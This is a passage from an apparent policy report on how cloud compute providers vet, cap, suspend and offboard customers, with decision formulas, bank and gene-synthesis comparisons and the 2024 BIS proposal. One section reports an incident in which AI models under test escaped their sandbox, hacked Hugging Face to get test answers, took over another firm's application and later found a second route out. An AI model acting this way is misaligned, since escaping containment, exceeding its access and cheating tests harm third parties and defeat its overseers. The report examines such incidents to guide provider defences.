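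The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* presents 2017 data from 19 large US banks. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one report for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. The banks also classed about 2.36 million customers as high-risk, and a median of roughly 6% of these were the subject of a report.

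These figures suggest that most first alerts come to nothing, but they do not give a false-alarm rate, because police may ignore a report about a real criminal or follow up one about an innocent person. Several alerts can also lead to a single report. The figures are old, and the institute, which lobbies for large banks, wanted the rules changed. Better official figures may take time, since GAO, the US government's audit office, found that federal agencies still needed a consistent way to track the results of their work against illicit finance.

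Account closures are closer to the decisions compute providers face. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) collected data from 34 firms for the year to June 2023. The middle half of these firms closed between 1% and 6.9% of their business accounts and suspended between 0.05% and 1.8%. The regulator gave ranges because the data were too inconsistent for averages. Many of the accounts were dormant, so the figures show how common closure is but little about how often firms made mistakes.

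The House of Commons Treasury Committee (2024) reports that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received 3,858 complaints about lost or refused accounts in 2023/24 and found for the customer in 36% of cases, up from 27% or less in each of the previous three years. People who complain are probably more likely to have a good case than those who don't, so the error rate across all closures may be much lower. An ombudsman can also uphold a complaint because the bank handled a justified closure badly.

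AI companies make similar decisions about their users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The true error rate could be higher or lower than either figure because most banned users never appealed. Nearly all of these were presumably small accounts that cost little to replace, unlike a 1,024-chip contract.

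#### A false alarm at a cloud provider

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the production account of Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' software. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's account. An automated action affected many Google Cloud accounts at once, and nobody at Google contacted Railway beforehand. Railway regained access about ten minutes after finding the cause, but the outage lasted about eight hours because disks, computers and network connections had to be restored separately. Railway had also designed its system so that services hosted elsewhere depended on the suspended account.

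Railway told reporters it spent about $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off $2m/month customer without warning* (2026). That is close to the monthly bill in the worked example. Google had not commented when The Stack published. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) says the suspension followed suspicious activity, but does not say what the activity was.

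This case shows that a provider can reverse a suspension in minutes and still cause hours of damage, which is a good reason to have a person call a customer of this size before any automated system acts. One case cannot show how common such errors are.

### A rule for deciding

Once it has reviewed a case, the provider has to decide how much doubt is too much. The answer depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let:

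- *p* be the probability that the customer is bad
- *L* be the loss from refusing an honest customer
- *H* be the harm from serving a bad one
- *r* be the share of that harm which refusal prevents

The last term is needed because a refused customer may rent chips elsewhere and do the same harm. *r* is close to 1 if every other provider would also refuse the customer, and close to 0 if another would accept them the next day.

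Serving the customer has an expected cost of *pH*. Refusing it costs *L* if the customer is honest, and leaves some of the harm in place if the customer is bad, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. Refusal is the better choice when:

- *pH* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*
- which simplifies to *prH* > (1 − *p*)*L*
- and then to *p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *rH*)

If *L* is $7 million (slightly more than the price of the order in the worked example), *H* is $500 million, and refusal prevents half the harm, the provider should refuse when the probability of misuse exceeds 7 ÷ (7 + 250), or 2.7%. If refusal prevents only a twentieth of the harm, the threshold rises to 7 ÷ (7 + 25), or 22%.

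| Harm from a bad customer | Threshold if refusal prevents 50% | Threshold if refusal prevents 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 22% | 74% |
| $500 million | 2.7% | 22% |
| $5 billion | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Some thresholds appear twice because only the product of *r* and *H* matters. Overestimating the harm tenfold has the same effect as overestimating tenfold the share of it that refusal prevents.

#### Does the rule justify automatic termination?

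After the first check in the base-rate example, a flagged customer had a 15% chance of being bad. Refusing all 117 flagged customers would be right only if the provider had no way to learn more, even though 15% is well above 2.7%, the rule's threshold for refusal when refusal prevents half the harm.

With a second review, the provider refuses 26 customers instead of 117. The table shows the harm prevented minus the losses from refusing honest customers.

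| Policy | If refusal prevents 50% | If refusal prevents 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all 117 flagged customers | $3,807 million | −$243 million |
| Refuse only those who fail a second review | $3,981 million | $336 million |

The second review does better in both columns. If refused customers can easily go elsewhere, automatic refusal is worse than doing nothing. Customers the review clears have about a 2% chance of being bad, below even the lower threshold, so the rule supports serving them.

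Reviews cost little by comparison. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a bank survey in which a suspicious activity report took an average of 21.41 hours, including checking records and following up with the customer. At that rate, 117 reviews would take about 2,500 hours, or little more than a year's work for one person. The bank lobby also ran that survey, and its estimate was ten times the government's, so the figure is more likely too high than too low. A review of a complicated holding company could still take much longer.

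#### What the rule leaves out

Legal duties come first. If a provider needs a licence to serve a customer and does not have one, it must refuse, even if it is certain the customer is harmless. A low probability of misuse does not excuse a breach of sanctions either.

Providers cannot sensibly put a dollar figure on some harms, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and a threshold calculated from such a figure would look far more precise than it is. For these harms, it is better to decide in advance what evidence will lead to refusal, and to take the case to a government agency early.

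The rule also leaves out options between full service and refusal. A capacity cap harms an honest customer less than refusal and limits what a bad one can do, so it is often the better choice while the evidence is weak. *L* rises once a training run is under way.

Finally, nobody knows *p* exactly, so the provider should write down a range and check whether the decision changes within it. If the range is 5% to 20%, the provider should refuse at every value in the range when the threshold is 2.7% and serve at every value when the threshold is 22%. More research into the customer would then matter less than a better estimate of how easily the customer could go elsewhere.

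The choice of evidence can also be unfair. For example, a provider that raises *p* for every customer with Chinese founders will refuse many honest people and may break discrimination law. A provider may have to check where a company is headquartered because the law can depend on it, but the law doesn't require it to check a founder's ancestry. The FCA found that British banks were turning customers away because of generalised concerns about the groups they belonged to, and reminded the banks not to take a generic approach to risk.

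### When a verified customer's AI agents attack others

Customer checks are designed to find people who lie about who they are or what they want. They offer little protection against an honest customer that loses control of its own AI systems.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, but no person had told them to attack another company.

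Egan and Heim had suggested that providers check that their customers are legitimate legal entities, partly to prevent a rogue AI system from acquiring computing power for itself. That check would not have helped here, because the agents were working inside a legitimate company's systems.

Suppose a neocloud rents chips to a well-known American developer, and the developer's agents begin a similar attack from the neocloud's data centre. The first sign is likely to be a complaint from the victim or unusual outgoing traffic. Freezing expansion would not stop an attack from chips the customer already has. The neocloud should first block the affected machines' internet access and then ask questions. Blocking only those machines may leave the rest of the customer's work running.

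The deadline must also be much shorter than ten days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a new rule for the company's own most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A provider could reasonably ask for an answer within the same time.

A provider should not assume that the customer whose machines are attacking is the attacker. OpenAI's agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used it as a base. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, who said the customer had left open a connection that let anyone on the internet run code. Modal would have seen suspicious activity from a customer who had been careless but had attacked nobody, and automatic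 termination would have punished one of the victims.

If the attack does come from the developer's own agents, the provider has an adverse finding about use but no evidence of bad intent. Its response should then depend on whether the attack is likely to happen again. OpenAI's account gives reason for caution, because one of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people handling a related security incident in early July did not understand their significance. The company repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet.

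A provider that restored full service as soon as such a customer reported a repair would therefore have acted too early. Before allowing the work to restart, it should ask for a written explanation of the cause, an outside test of the new safeguards, and the name of someone with authority to stop the run. OpenAI has since clarified its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

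By default, a provider should suspend only the affected work, if it can separate that work from the rest of the account. Termination would need stronger evidence, such as concealment, a refusal to stop, or a second attack after the customer promised that the problem was solved. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, then notified Hugging Face and went public the next day. A provider should count prompt disclosure like this in the customer's favour, or customers will have a reason to keep quiet.

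### When the provider depends on the customer

When one customer supplies most of a neocloud's revenue, the people judging a red flag about that customer know they could lose their jobs if they give the wrong answer.

The decision rule can appear to justify this bias. Suppose the customer's contract is worth $700 million, a hundred times the loss in the earlier calculation. If the neocloud uses that figure for *L* and keeps *H* at $500 million, with refusal preventing half the harm, the threshold rises from 2.7% to 74%, so it could keep serving a customer that was more likely than not to be bad.

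But a customer with a hundred times as many chips can probably do more harm. If *H* also rises a hundredfold, the threshold goes back to 2.7%. Lost revenue can also overstate *L*, because the provider may be able to rent the same chips to somebody else. The provider bears the lost revenue, while most of the harm falls on other people, so its staff will tend to overestimate the lost revenue and overlook the harm.

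Small customers can suffer from the opposite bias. The FCA found that one reason banks refused or closed accounts was the cost of enhanced due diligence. A neocloud might likewise turn away a start-up because investigating its holding company would use up the profit on the order. That is usually a legitimate commercial decision, but the provider should record it as one and not as a concern about misuse.

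No study appears to have measured either bias among compute providers, so the case for safeguards rests on incentives. Several are cheap:

- Sales staff can supply facts about the customer but have no vote, and nobody whose bonus depends on the account takes part in the decision.
- The provider sets its thresholds before a case arises, and reviewers first see the file without the customer's name or the contract's value. This works less well for the very largest customers, whom reviewers will recognise anyway.
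- An executive who overrules the reviewers signs a written explanation, which goes to the board with the reviewers' original advice.
- Once a year, an outside auditor compares how the provider treated similar red flags at large and small customers.

The third safeguard is probably the most useful for a neocloud with one dominant customer. The neocloud's chief executive will be involved in any decision to cut that customer off, whatever the procedure says, and a signed explanation at least makes one person answerable for keeping the customer. A board that also fears losing the revenue may still approve keeping them, so the auditor should be able to see the file too.

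## Declining a new customer or capping its capacity

A provider that turns away a new customer, or starts it on fewer chips than it ordered, does not interrupt any work. It can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need to stop a training run. The customer is still worse off, because it has to look elsewhere or wait.

US law has no general procedure for declining a new customer or capping its capacity. The Commerce Department drafted one in 2024 that never took effect, but the draft is a useful guide to the decisions a provider has to make.

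### The 2024 proposal on customer identification

The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have covered US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, including US resellers but not foreign subsidiaries. Each company would have had to write a customer identification program, a set of procedures for identifying its foreign customers and their beneficial owners. The procedures would have had to give the company "a reasonable belief" that it knew each customer's true identity.

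The rule would not have applied to customers whose beneficial owners were all American, once the provider had taken reasonable care to establish this. In the worked example, the lawyer named two people who together own 60% of the AI company through a holding company. If they share the stake equally, each owns 30%, which is above the 25% threshold for beneficial ownership. The rule would therefore have covered the company if either of them were foreign, even if it was otherwise American.

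The provider would collect at least a name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

#### When the provider cannot verify the customer

BIS did not list the customers a provider must refuse. It proposed that each provider write its own procedures on four points:

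- when it should not open an account
- how a customer may use an account during the checks, for example with restricted permissions or closer monitoring
- when it should close an account after the checks have failed, and when it may keep the account open under measures such as extra monitoring
- what redress or other help it offers to customers it could not verify, or whose information may have been compromised

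The third point is surprisingly lenient, because a provider could have kept serving a customer that had failed verification, as long as its procedures allowed this and it monitored the account.

The draft is unclear about whether customers can use an account before the provider has verified them. One paragraph calls for verification "prior to opening the Account", but the next allows for customers who use an account while the provider is still verifying them. BIS asked the public whether it should permit access before successful verification, so it had probably not decided.

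The reporting duties were stricter. Every year, the provider would tell the Commerce Department how many foreign customers' accounts it had not verified. For each account, it would give the opening date, a timetable for the remaining checks, and the date it would end access if those checks failed. It would also explain how it would stop these customers from opening new accounts. These reports would make it hard for a provider to leave a doubtful customer on provisional access indefinitely. A neocloud could usefully keep the same list for its own board.

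BIS said little about redress. It wanted providers to plan for legitimate customers who fail the checks, and for people whose details a fraudster has used to open an account. It did not propose an independent reviewer or a deadline for answering them.

#### Resellers and government orders

The draft left providers less discretion over foreign resellers. If a provider received evidence that a reseller had no working identification program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account. The provider had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of misuse. BIS asked for comments on the contractual difficulties this might cause. The reseller's customers may be honest, and 30 days gives them little time to move a large project.

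After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary would also have been able to forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a foreign jurisdiction. Before acting against a foreign person, the Secretary would have had to consider whether milder measures were enough.

#### Present status

The proposal is not in force. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, but no final rule appears to have followed.

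The proposal rested on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which supported the parts on resellers and on reporting large training runs. He did not revoke the 2021 order at that time. That order supported the basic identity checks, so BIS may still be able to finish that part. For now, a US provider that follows the draft does so voluntarily.

Some companies and individuals who commented on an earlier version doubted that the checks would work, saying skilled attackers would get past them. Others warned that the special powers would send foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

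### How gene-synthesis companies handle unverified buyers

Gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, have a similar problem because some sequences could help a buyer create a dangerous virus. The US health department's voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) recommends that these companies compare orders with known sequences of concern. If an order matches, the company should ask more about the buyer and the intended use. If it still cannot establish that the buyer is legitimate, it should withhold the order and contact the FBI.

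This default is stricter than the one BIS proposed for cloud accounts, but a DNA company is better placed to apply it because it can read the sequences it sells and withhold one dangerous item while supplying the rest of the order. A compute provider cannot see the customer's code, so it would have to refuse the whole project.

Quantity also matters less for DNA than for compute. A laboratory can copy a small sample many times, so sending a suspicious buyer a tenth of the usual amount would achieve very little. An AI company with 128 chips can do much less in a month than one with 1,024, so a compute provider, unlike a DNA company, has the middle option of accepting a customer but capping its capacity.

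Compute providers and DNA suppliers are both vulnerable to buyers who split their orders. Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that 36 of 38 DNA suppliers sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

### Access tiers at AI companies

AI companies have begun to give verified customers more access than unverified ones. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for developers using its API. Someone at the organisation has to provide a government-issued identity document before it can use some of the most advanced models. Developers who decline can still use other models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it slower to open many accounts.

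OpenAI applied the idea to cyber risk in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber. Security professionals who verify their identity can get help with defensive work that the models might otherwise refuse because it resembles hacking.

Unlike a capacity cap, which limits how much a customer can use, these schemes limit which capabilities it can use. They also depend mainly on identifying a person or an organisation. In the worked example, an employee with a genuine passport could pass such a check without revealing anything about the holding company. Anthropic made ownership a criterion in September 2025, when it barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it does not serve, such as China.

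OpenAI's usage tiers raise a developer's limits as it spends more and its account gets older. A high tier shows that a customer pays its bills, but a well-funded front company could reach one as fast as an honest start-up, so a compute provider should not treat a good payment record as proof of identity.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a law requiring providers to deny unverified users computing power above a set threshold, which implies that those users could still rent smaller amounts.

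### How to cap a customer

A provider can limit a customer through its software, its hardware or its contract. Each method has a different weakness.

| Method | What it does | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Account quota | Software rejects requests for more than a set number of chips | That the customer has no other account |
| Reserved-cluster size | The provider connects the customer to a fixed group of servers | That the customer is the only one using them |
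| Contract clause | The customer agrees that it will get more chips only after it passes named checks | That anyone enforces the limit |
| Staged release | The provider raises the limit as the customer passes each check | That the customer will behave the same way with more chips |

Large cloud providers already use quotas. Amazon Web Services, for example, sets them for each account and region, and new accounts generally start with a quota of zero for its most powerful AI servers. These quotas mostly help providers ration hardware and limit unpaid bills, but staff who approve an increase could also check who owns the customer. They would need to look at the customer's total quota, because 128 chips in each of three regions adds up to 384.

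A neocloud that rents out whole servers can cap a customer's capacity by leaving servers beyond the customer's limit disconnected. This is harder to get around than a quota, but the customer may still let another company log in.

A neocloud that has promised 1,024 chips and delivers 128 may be in breach, so the contract should include a clause allowing the cap. The clause should name the documents the customer has to produce, the deadline, and what happens if the customer misses it. It should also specify who pays for the other 896 chips in the meantime. The neocloud could rent them out by the hour while it waits, provided it can get them back in time.

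A schedule for the worked example might look like this:

| What the neocloud has confirmed | Chips | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| The company exists, its bank account is in its own name, and neither named owner is on a sanctions list | 128 | 2.0 million |
| The share register and identity documents support the lawyer's letter | 700 | 11.1 million |
| Independent evidence shows where the ultimate parent has its headquarters and who is providing the $6.6 million | 1,024 | 16.2 million |

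The neocloud's checks become stricter as the number of chips increases. Asking for everything at the start might delay an honest company by weeks if the company is registered in a country with a slow registry. But the neocloud can't leave every check until the end, because by then the customer would already have most of the chips it wanted.

### What staying under 12 million TPP achieves

The full order exceeds the threshold in BIS's November rule, but the middle stage does not. If the AI company's ultimate parent turns out to be Chinese, a neocloud that has supplied only 700 chips will not have crossed the threshold with this customer.

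H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the largest order of whole servers below the threshold is 94 servers, or 752 chips. A 95th server would take the total to about 12.03 million. A cap of around 700 chips leaves room for spare servers and counting errors.

If the neocloud takes the safer course of adding its Chinese customers together, existing customers may already use some of the allowance. For example, if it rents 400 H100s to another Chinese company at the same site, renting out 700 more would bring the total to 17.4 million TPP. To stay within the allowance, it could offer the new customer only 44 servers, or 352 chips.

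#### Why a cap is no defence to a known prohibited use

The restriction on supporting AI training for weapons or military intelligence applies however few chips the customer uses. If an engineer at the neocloud learns on day 20 that the model is for Chinese military intelligence, capping the customer at 700 chips does not make the service lawful.

Financial sanctions have no minimum quantity either, and US authorities can penalise a provider that did not know its customer belonged to a sanctioned person. Supplying a customer whose ownership is in doubt therefore carries some legal risk even at 128 chips, and a cap is a poor response if the evidence points to a sanctioned owner.

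A provider should also avoid helping a customer stay under the threshold artificially. Suppose a sales manager suggests by email that a Chinese company split its order between two new subsidiaries, each with 512 chips. Both subsidiaries would have the same ultimate parent, so this would probably not avoid the November rule. The EAR also forbid acting with intent to evade them, so the email could turn a mistake about ownership into a much more serious offence.

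#### Limits on speed and limits on total computing power

Because TPP is a rate, a cap based on it does not limit how much a customer can compute over time. If the work in the example divides evenly, the training run would take:

- 1,024 chips: 90 days
- 700 chips: 132 days
- 128 chips: 720 days

A customer capped at 700 chips could therefore finish the same model six weeks late, while one capped at 128 would need almost two years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

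To limit a customer's total compute, the provider has to count calculations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits of the total supplied to each customer, based on billing records, usage data and logs of which clusters the customer used. The provider can calculate the total by multiplying together a chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the customer uses, the number of seconds and the number of chips.

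An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the customer achieves 40% of that, a reasonable figure for a large training run, the total for the order is:

- 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds × 1,024 chips ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations

A limit of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would stop the run after about 57 days on 1,024 chips, or 84 days on 700. These estimates assume the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a figure the provider may not be able to measure precisely. If the true figure were 30%, the customer would have done a quarter less computing than the provider thought. A limit in chip-hours is easier to put in a contract because both sides can check it against the bill.

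### Customers with several accounts or providers

The neocloud should apply a cap to the combined capacity of all customers with the same ultimate parent, not to each company that signs a contract. Otherwise, an owner could get around the cap by opening a second account.

The neocloud may already have much of the information it needs to connect accounts. Heim and colleagues note that providers typically collect customers' locations, time zones, device languages and IP addresses. If two supposedly unrelated start-ups log in from the same IP address and pay from the same bank account, the neocloud should ask why. The overlap is a red flag but doesn't prove common ownership, since the start-ups may only share an office and an accountant.

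It is much harder to detect a customer that uses several providers. Two neoclouds that each allow it 700 H100s would together supply 22.2 million TPP, and they might not know about each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this a weakness of customer checks, because a refused customer can divide its work among providers or countries, and each provider's records cover only its own service. The same paper reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training across providers.

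Splitting a large training run between two distant sites usually makes it slower and harder to manage, because the chips constantly exchange data. Small experiments, and copies of a finished model that answer users separately, are much easier to split. A cap at one provider is therefore more likely to hold back a single large training run than a service built from many small pieces.

Providers could compare records, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that audits would probably need an information-sharing platform for this. Customers would have reason to object because their orders reveal their business plans, and competitors who exchange such details may breach competition law. The 2024 proposal would have let US providers share threat information while keeping customer records confidential, but a platform that added up each customer's chips would need to share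 more than that.

Until such a platform exists, a provider can ask the customer to state in writing what other compute it rents and to report any change. If the provider later discovers that the statement was false, it has an adverse finding against the customer rather than just a suspicion.

### The case for and against caps

The main advantage of a cap is that the provider can reverse it. If the share register arrives on day ten, the neocloud can release the other 896 chips the same afternoon, although the customer will have lost ten days' use of them. After a refusal, the customer may already have signed a contract elsewhere by then.

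A cap also costs an honest customer less than refusal. The earlier decision rule used *p* (the probability that the customer is bad), *L* (the loss from refusing an honest one), *H* (the harm from a bad one) and *r* (the share of it that refusal prevents). A cap needs two more terms:

- *K* is the cost of the cap to an honest customer
- *c* is the share of the harm that the cap prevents

Capping is better than full service when *p* > *K* ÷ (*K* + *cH*). If refusal prevents more harm than the cap, refusal becomes the best choice when *p* > (*L* − *K*) ÷ ((*L* − *K*) + (*r* − *c*)*H*).

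Take the earlier figures of $7 million for *L*, $500 million for *H* and 50% for *r*. Suppose a short cap costs an honest customer $0.7 million and prevents 30% of the harm. Then:

- cap rather than serve in full above 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 150), or 0.5%
- refuse rather than cap above 6.3 ÷ (6.3 + 100), or 5.9%

The provider should therefore cap the customer when *p* is between 0.5% and 5.9%. If capping were not an option, it would refuse whenever *p* was above 2.7%. These percentages depend on invented figures, but the formula implies more generally that refusal is never the better choice when a cap prevents at least as much harm and burdens an honest customer less.

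Capping a new customer's capacity could be better than refusing the customer if it can easily rent elsewhere, because the provider can keep watching a capped customer. The provider sees its payments, internet addresses and pattern of use, and may discover who owns it. But this advantage is limited, because a careful customer can behave well on 128 chips and wait for the rest.

Every cap should have an end date, because an open-ended cap could reward customers who don't cooperate. A company that never sends its share register could keep 128 chips indefinitely, while a more open competitor spends money on lawyers and certified documents. If the customer misses the deadline without a good reason, the provider should refuse the rest of the order and set a date for ending the provisional service, as BIS proposed for unverified accounts.

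Critics can also argue that a cap slows misuse without preventing it, and this objection is strong when the suspected misuse needs few chips. A criminal group could use a single server to run an existing model that helps with cyberattacks, so a limit of 128 chips would barely hinder it. Egan and Heim accepted that even full checks on large customers would not catch every model that malicious people develop or use, and left those cases to other safeguards.

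The objection is weaker when the worry is about training a large model, because a low cap can delay the project by months and give the provider time to investigate. The neocloud in the worked example should be willing to cap a company whose owners it cannot yet confirm. If it has evidence that the company plans to attack hospitals, it should refuse to supply any chips.

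## Stopping service while a training run is under way

A provider that stops a training run interrupts work that has already cost money and must decide what happens to the unfinished model. The interruption usually does little damage, because large runs routinely stop and restart. Most of the cost comes afterwards, while the chips sit idle and the customer waits for a decision.

### How checkpoints work

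Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The current weights are held in the chips' memory and are lost when the run stops, so the training software regularly saves them in a checkpoint. *Leto* (2026) explains that after a failure, the run returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the computing done since.

A full checkpoint also holds the optimiser state (figures the software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight) and a record of how much of its data the run has processed. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the full checkpoint took up 923 GB, while a copy of the weights for running the model took up about 225 GB. A customer needs the full checkpoint to resume training exactly where it stopped, but can run the model with the smaller copy.

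### How often large runs save and restart

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes months of training on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips. The operators saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours at first and every 81.5 minutes later. They lost an average of 0.98 hours of work per stop over 23 abnormal stops. They could lose two or three hours in an unexpected stop, but they lost only three to six minutes if they stopped the run just after a save.

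Restarting a run takes time too. The run in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used 6,144 chips and recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days, or about one every five hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step and 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed. Other teams have been slower. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) just to set up communication among 2,048 chips. Lablup puts the median downtime at 1.9 hours when software restarted the run and 3.3 hours when people did.

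Training runs on bigger clusters are interrupted more often. Lablup notes that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, or roughly one every three hours. A customer that says any interruption would destroy a run of this size is probably exaggerating, unless it has saved no checkpoints.

### What a stop costs in the worked example

Suppose the AI company in the worked example saves a checkpoint every three hours, a slightly longer interval than Lablup's. The neocloud stops the run without warning on day 45 and investigates for 14 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the figures are:

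- One hour of the cluster: 1,024 × $3 = $3,072
- Lost work, at most: 3 hours × $3,072 = $9,216
- A slow restart by hand: 3.3 hours × $3,072 = about $10,100
- One idle day: 24 hours × $3,072 = $73,728
- Fourteen idle days: 14 × $73,728 = $1,032,192

The lost work costs at most about $9,200, and on average about half that if the stop comes at a random moment. Even with a slow restart, the interruption costs less than $20,000, but holding the cluster idle for two weeks costs $1.03 million. The company will also finish its model at least two weeks late, which may matter more to it than the rent if a competitor is about to release a similar one.

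A provider that wants to limit the damage should therefore shorten the investigation. Finishing one day sooner saves eight times as much as the best-timed stop could. It helps to have the questions ready and a reviewer available before interrupting the run.

The contract should settle who pays for the idle time. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer could owe the full $1.03 million for chips the provider has switched off, and the customer may claim the money back if the suspicion proves wrong.

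The neocloud could also rent the chips to somebody else while it investigates. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the recent neocloud price for completed rentals, 14 days would bring in about $943,000 and reduce the loss to roughly $90,000. But a customer cleared on day five would have to wait for the new rental to end. It seems fairer to reserve the cluster for a short, fixed period and tell the customer the end date.

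### When a stop costs much more

These figures are for a customer that is only training a model, has saved a recent checkpoint and will be able to retrieve it. If any of these conditions is not met, an abrupt stop can do far more damage.

A suspended training run can resume from a checkpoint, but restarting a live service does not make up for the time its users went without it, such as a week in which a hospital could not use its model. Before suspending anything, the provider should find out what else runs on the account and, if the evidence allows, give the users of any live services time to move.

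Some checkpoints are also less secure than the customer thinks. *FlashNext-RL* describes saving full checkpoints to the training server's own disk, which took only about 70 seconds but meant that they would be lost if anyone replaced the server. If the company in the worked example had done the same, and the neocloud had wiped the servers for another tenant on day 46, the company would have lost 45 days of computing worth about $3.3 million. The provider should leave the local disks untouched until it knows that a usable copy exists elsewhere.

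Suspending an entire account usually cuts off storage as well as chips. The checkpoints survive, but the customer can't take them to another provider, so every day of the investigation delays the whole project. A provider that can stop the chips but leave storage readable will do an honest customer much less harm.

### Pause, cut-off or termination

A provider can stop a run in three ways, which differ mainly in how much warning the customer gets and whether the run can resume.

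| Method | What happens | Lost work in the example | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced pause | The provider names a time, and the customer saves an extra checkpoint and stops cleanly | Almost none | Missing documents and other verification failures |
| Immediate cut-off | The provider stops the chips without warning but keeps the data | Up to $9,216 | An attack in progress, a sanctions listing, or a real risk that the customer will destroy evidence |
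| Termination | The provider ends the contract and eventually deletes the data | Everything the customer cannot retrieve | A confirmed serious breach, or a legal bar that no licence will lift |

Some software can already handle an announced pause. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training system, WeChat-YATT, that tries to save an extra checkpoint when its operator needs the machines for something else, and can then resume on a different number of chips. This would suit a neocloud that wants to cut a customer from 1,024 chips to 700 while it resolves a doubt about who owns the customer. Not every customer's software can resume this way.

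Announcing a pause in advance gives a dishonest customer time to copy its model and delete logs. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the 225 GB of weights in *FlashNext-RL* would take about three minutes to copy and the full checkpoint about 12 minutes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a much larger checkpoint of 7.7 TB, which would take about an hour and three-quarters. A day's notice would therefore be ample for copying any of these and deleting logs afterwards.

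If the neocloud runs the storage system, it may be able to stop a run without warning the customer or losing much work. Saving a checkpoint sends a burst of data to storage, and Lablup identified 406 of these bursts in its monitoring data. The neocloud can wait for the next burst to finish and then stop the run. Losing three to six minutes of work would cost about $150 to $310. This method is worth considering when the neocloud distrusts the customer but does not face an emergency.

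### California's proposed shutdown duty

California's Senate Bill 1047 (2024) was an early attempt to require operators of very large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The requirement would have applied to customers who used enough computing power to train a "covered model", broadly one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Operators would also have had to identify these customers, ask about their business purpose and keep records.

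The company in the worked example ordered about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, only 3% of the bill's threshold. The neocloud would probably have been exempt too, because the bill covered only clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit.

The bill required cluster operators to be able to shut a customer down, but it did not specify when they had to do so, whether they had to notify the customer, or what would happen to the customer's checkpoints. It required developers who shut down their own models to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it put no such duty on cluster operators, who would probably know less about what depended on a model.

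Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and took too little account of where people used them. Senate Bill 53, the advanced AI law that California passed a year later, left out the duties on cluster operators.

Most providers can already stop a customer's chips, so a law like this would mainly affect preparation. An operator required to show that it could shut down a customer promptly would need to know which accounts belonged to the customer and who had authority to order the shutdown. It makes sense to establish both before an emergency, whatever the law requires.

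### The offboarding steps

If the run is not going to resume, the provider has to end the customer relationship after stopping the chips. The order of the steps matters, because the provider cannot recover data it deletes too early, and the customer may remove evidence before losing access.

1. **Secure the evidence.** The provider copies its records of payments, logins, network traffic and chip use to a place that neither the customer nor the sales team can alter. It does this first because some records exist only on the rented machines. The team behind *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a small language model, found during its run that it had been copying checkpoints to its own computers but not the logs and measurements. If the provider needs the customer's own files, it should take a sealed copy and leave it unread until it has a legal basis for opening it.
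2. **Stop expansion.** It blocks new chips, automatic renewals and new accounts under the same owner.
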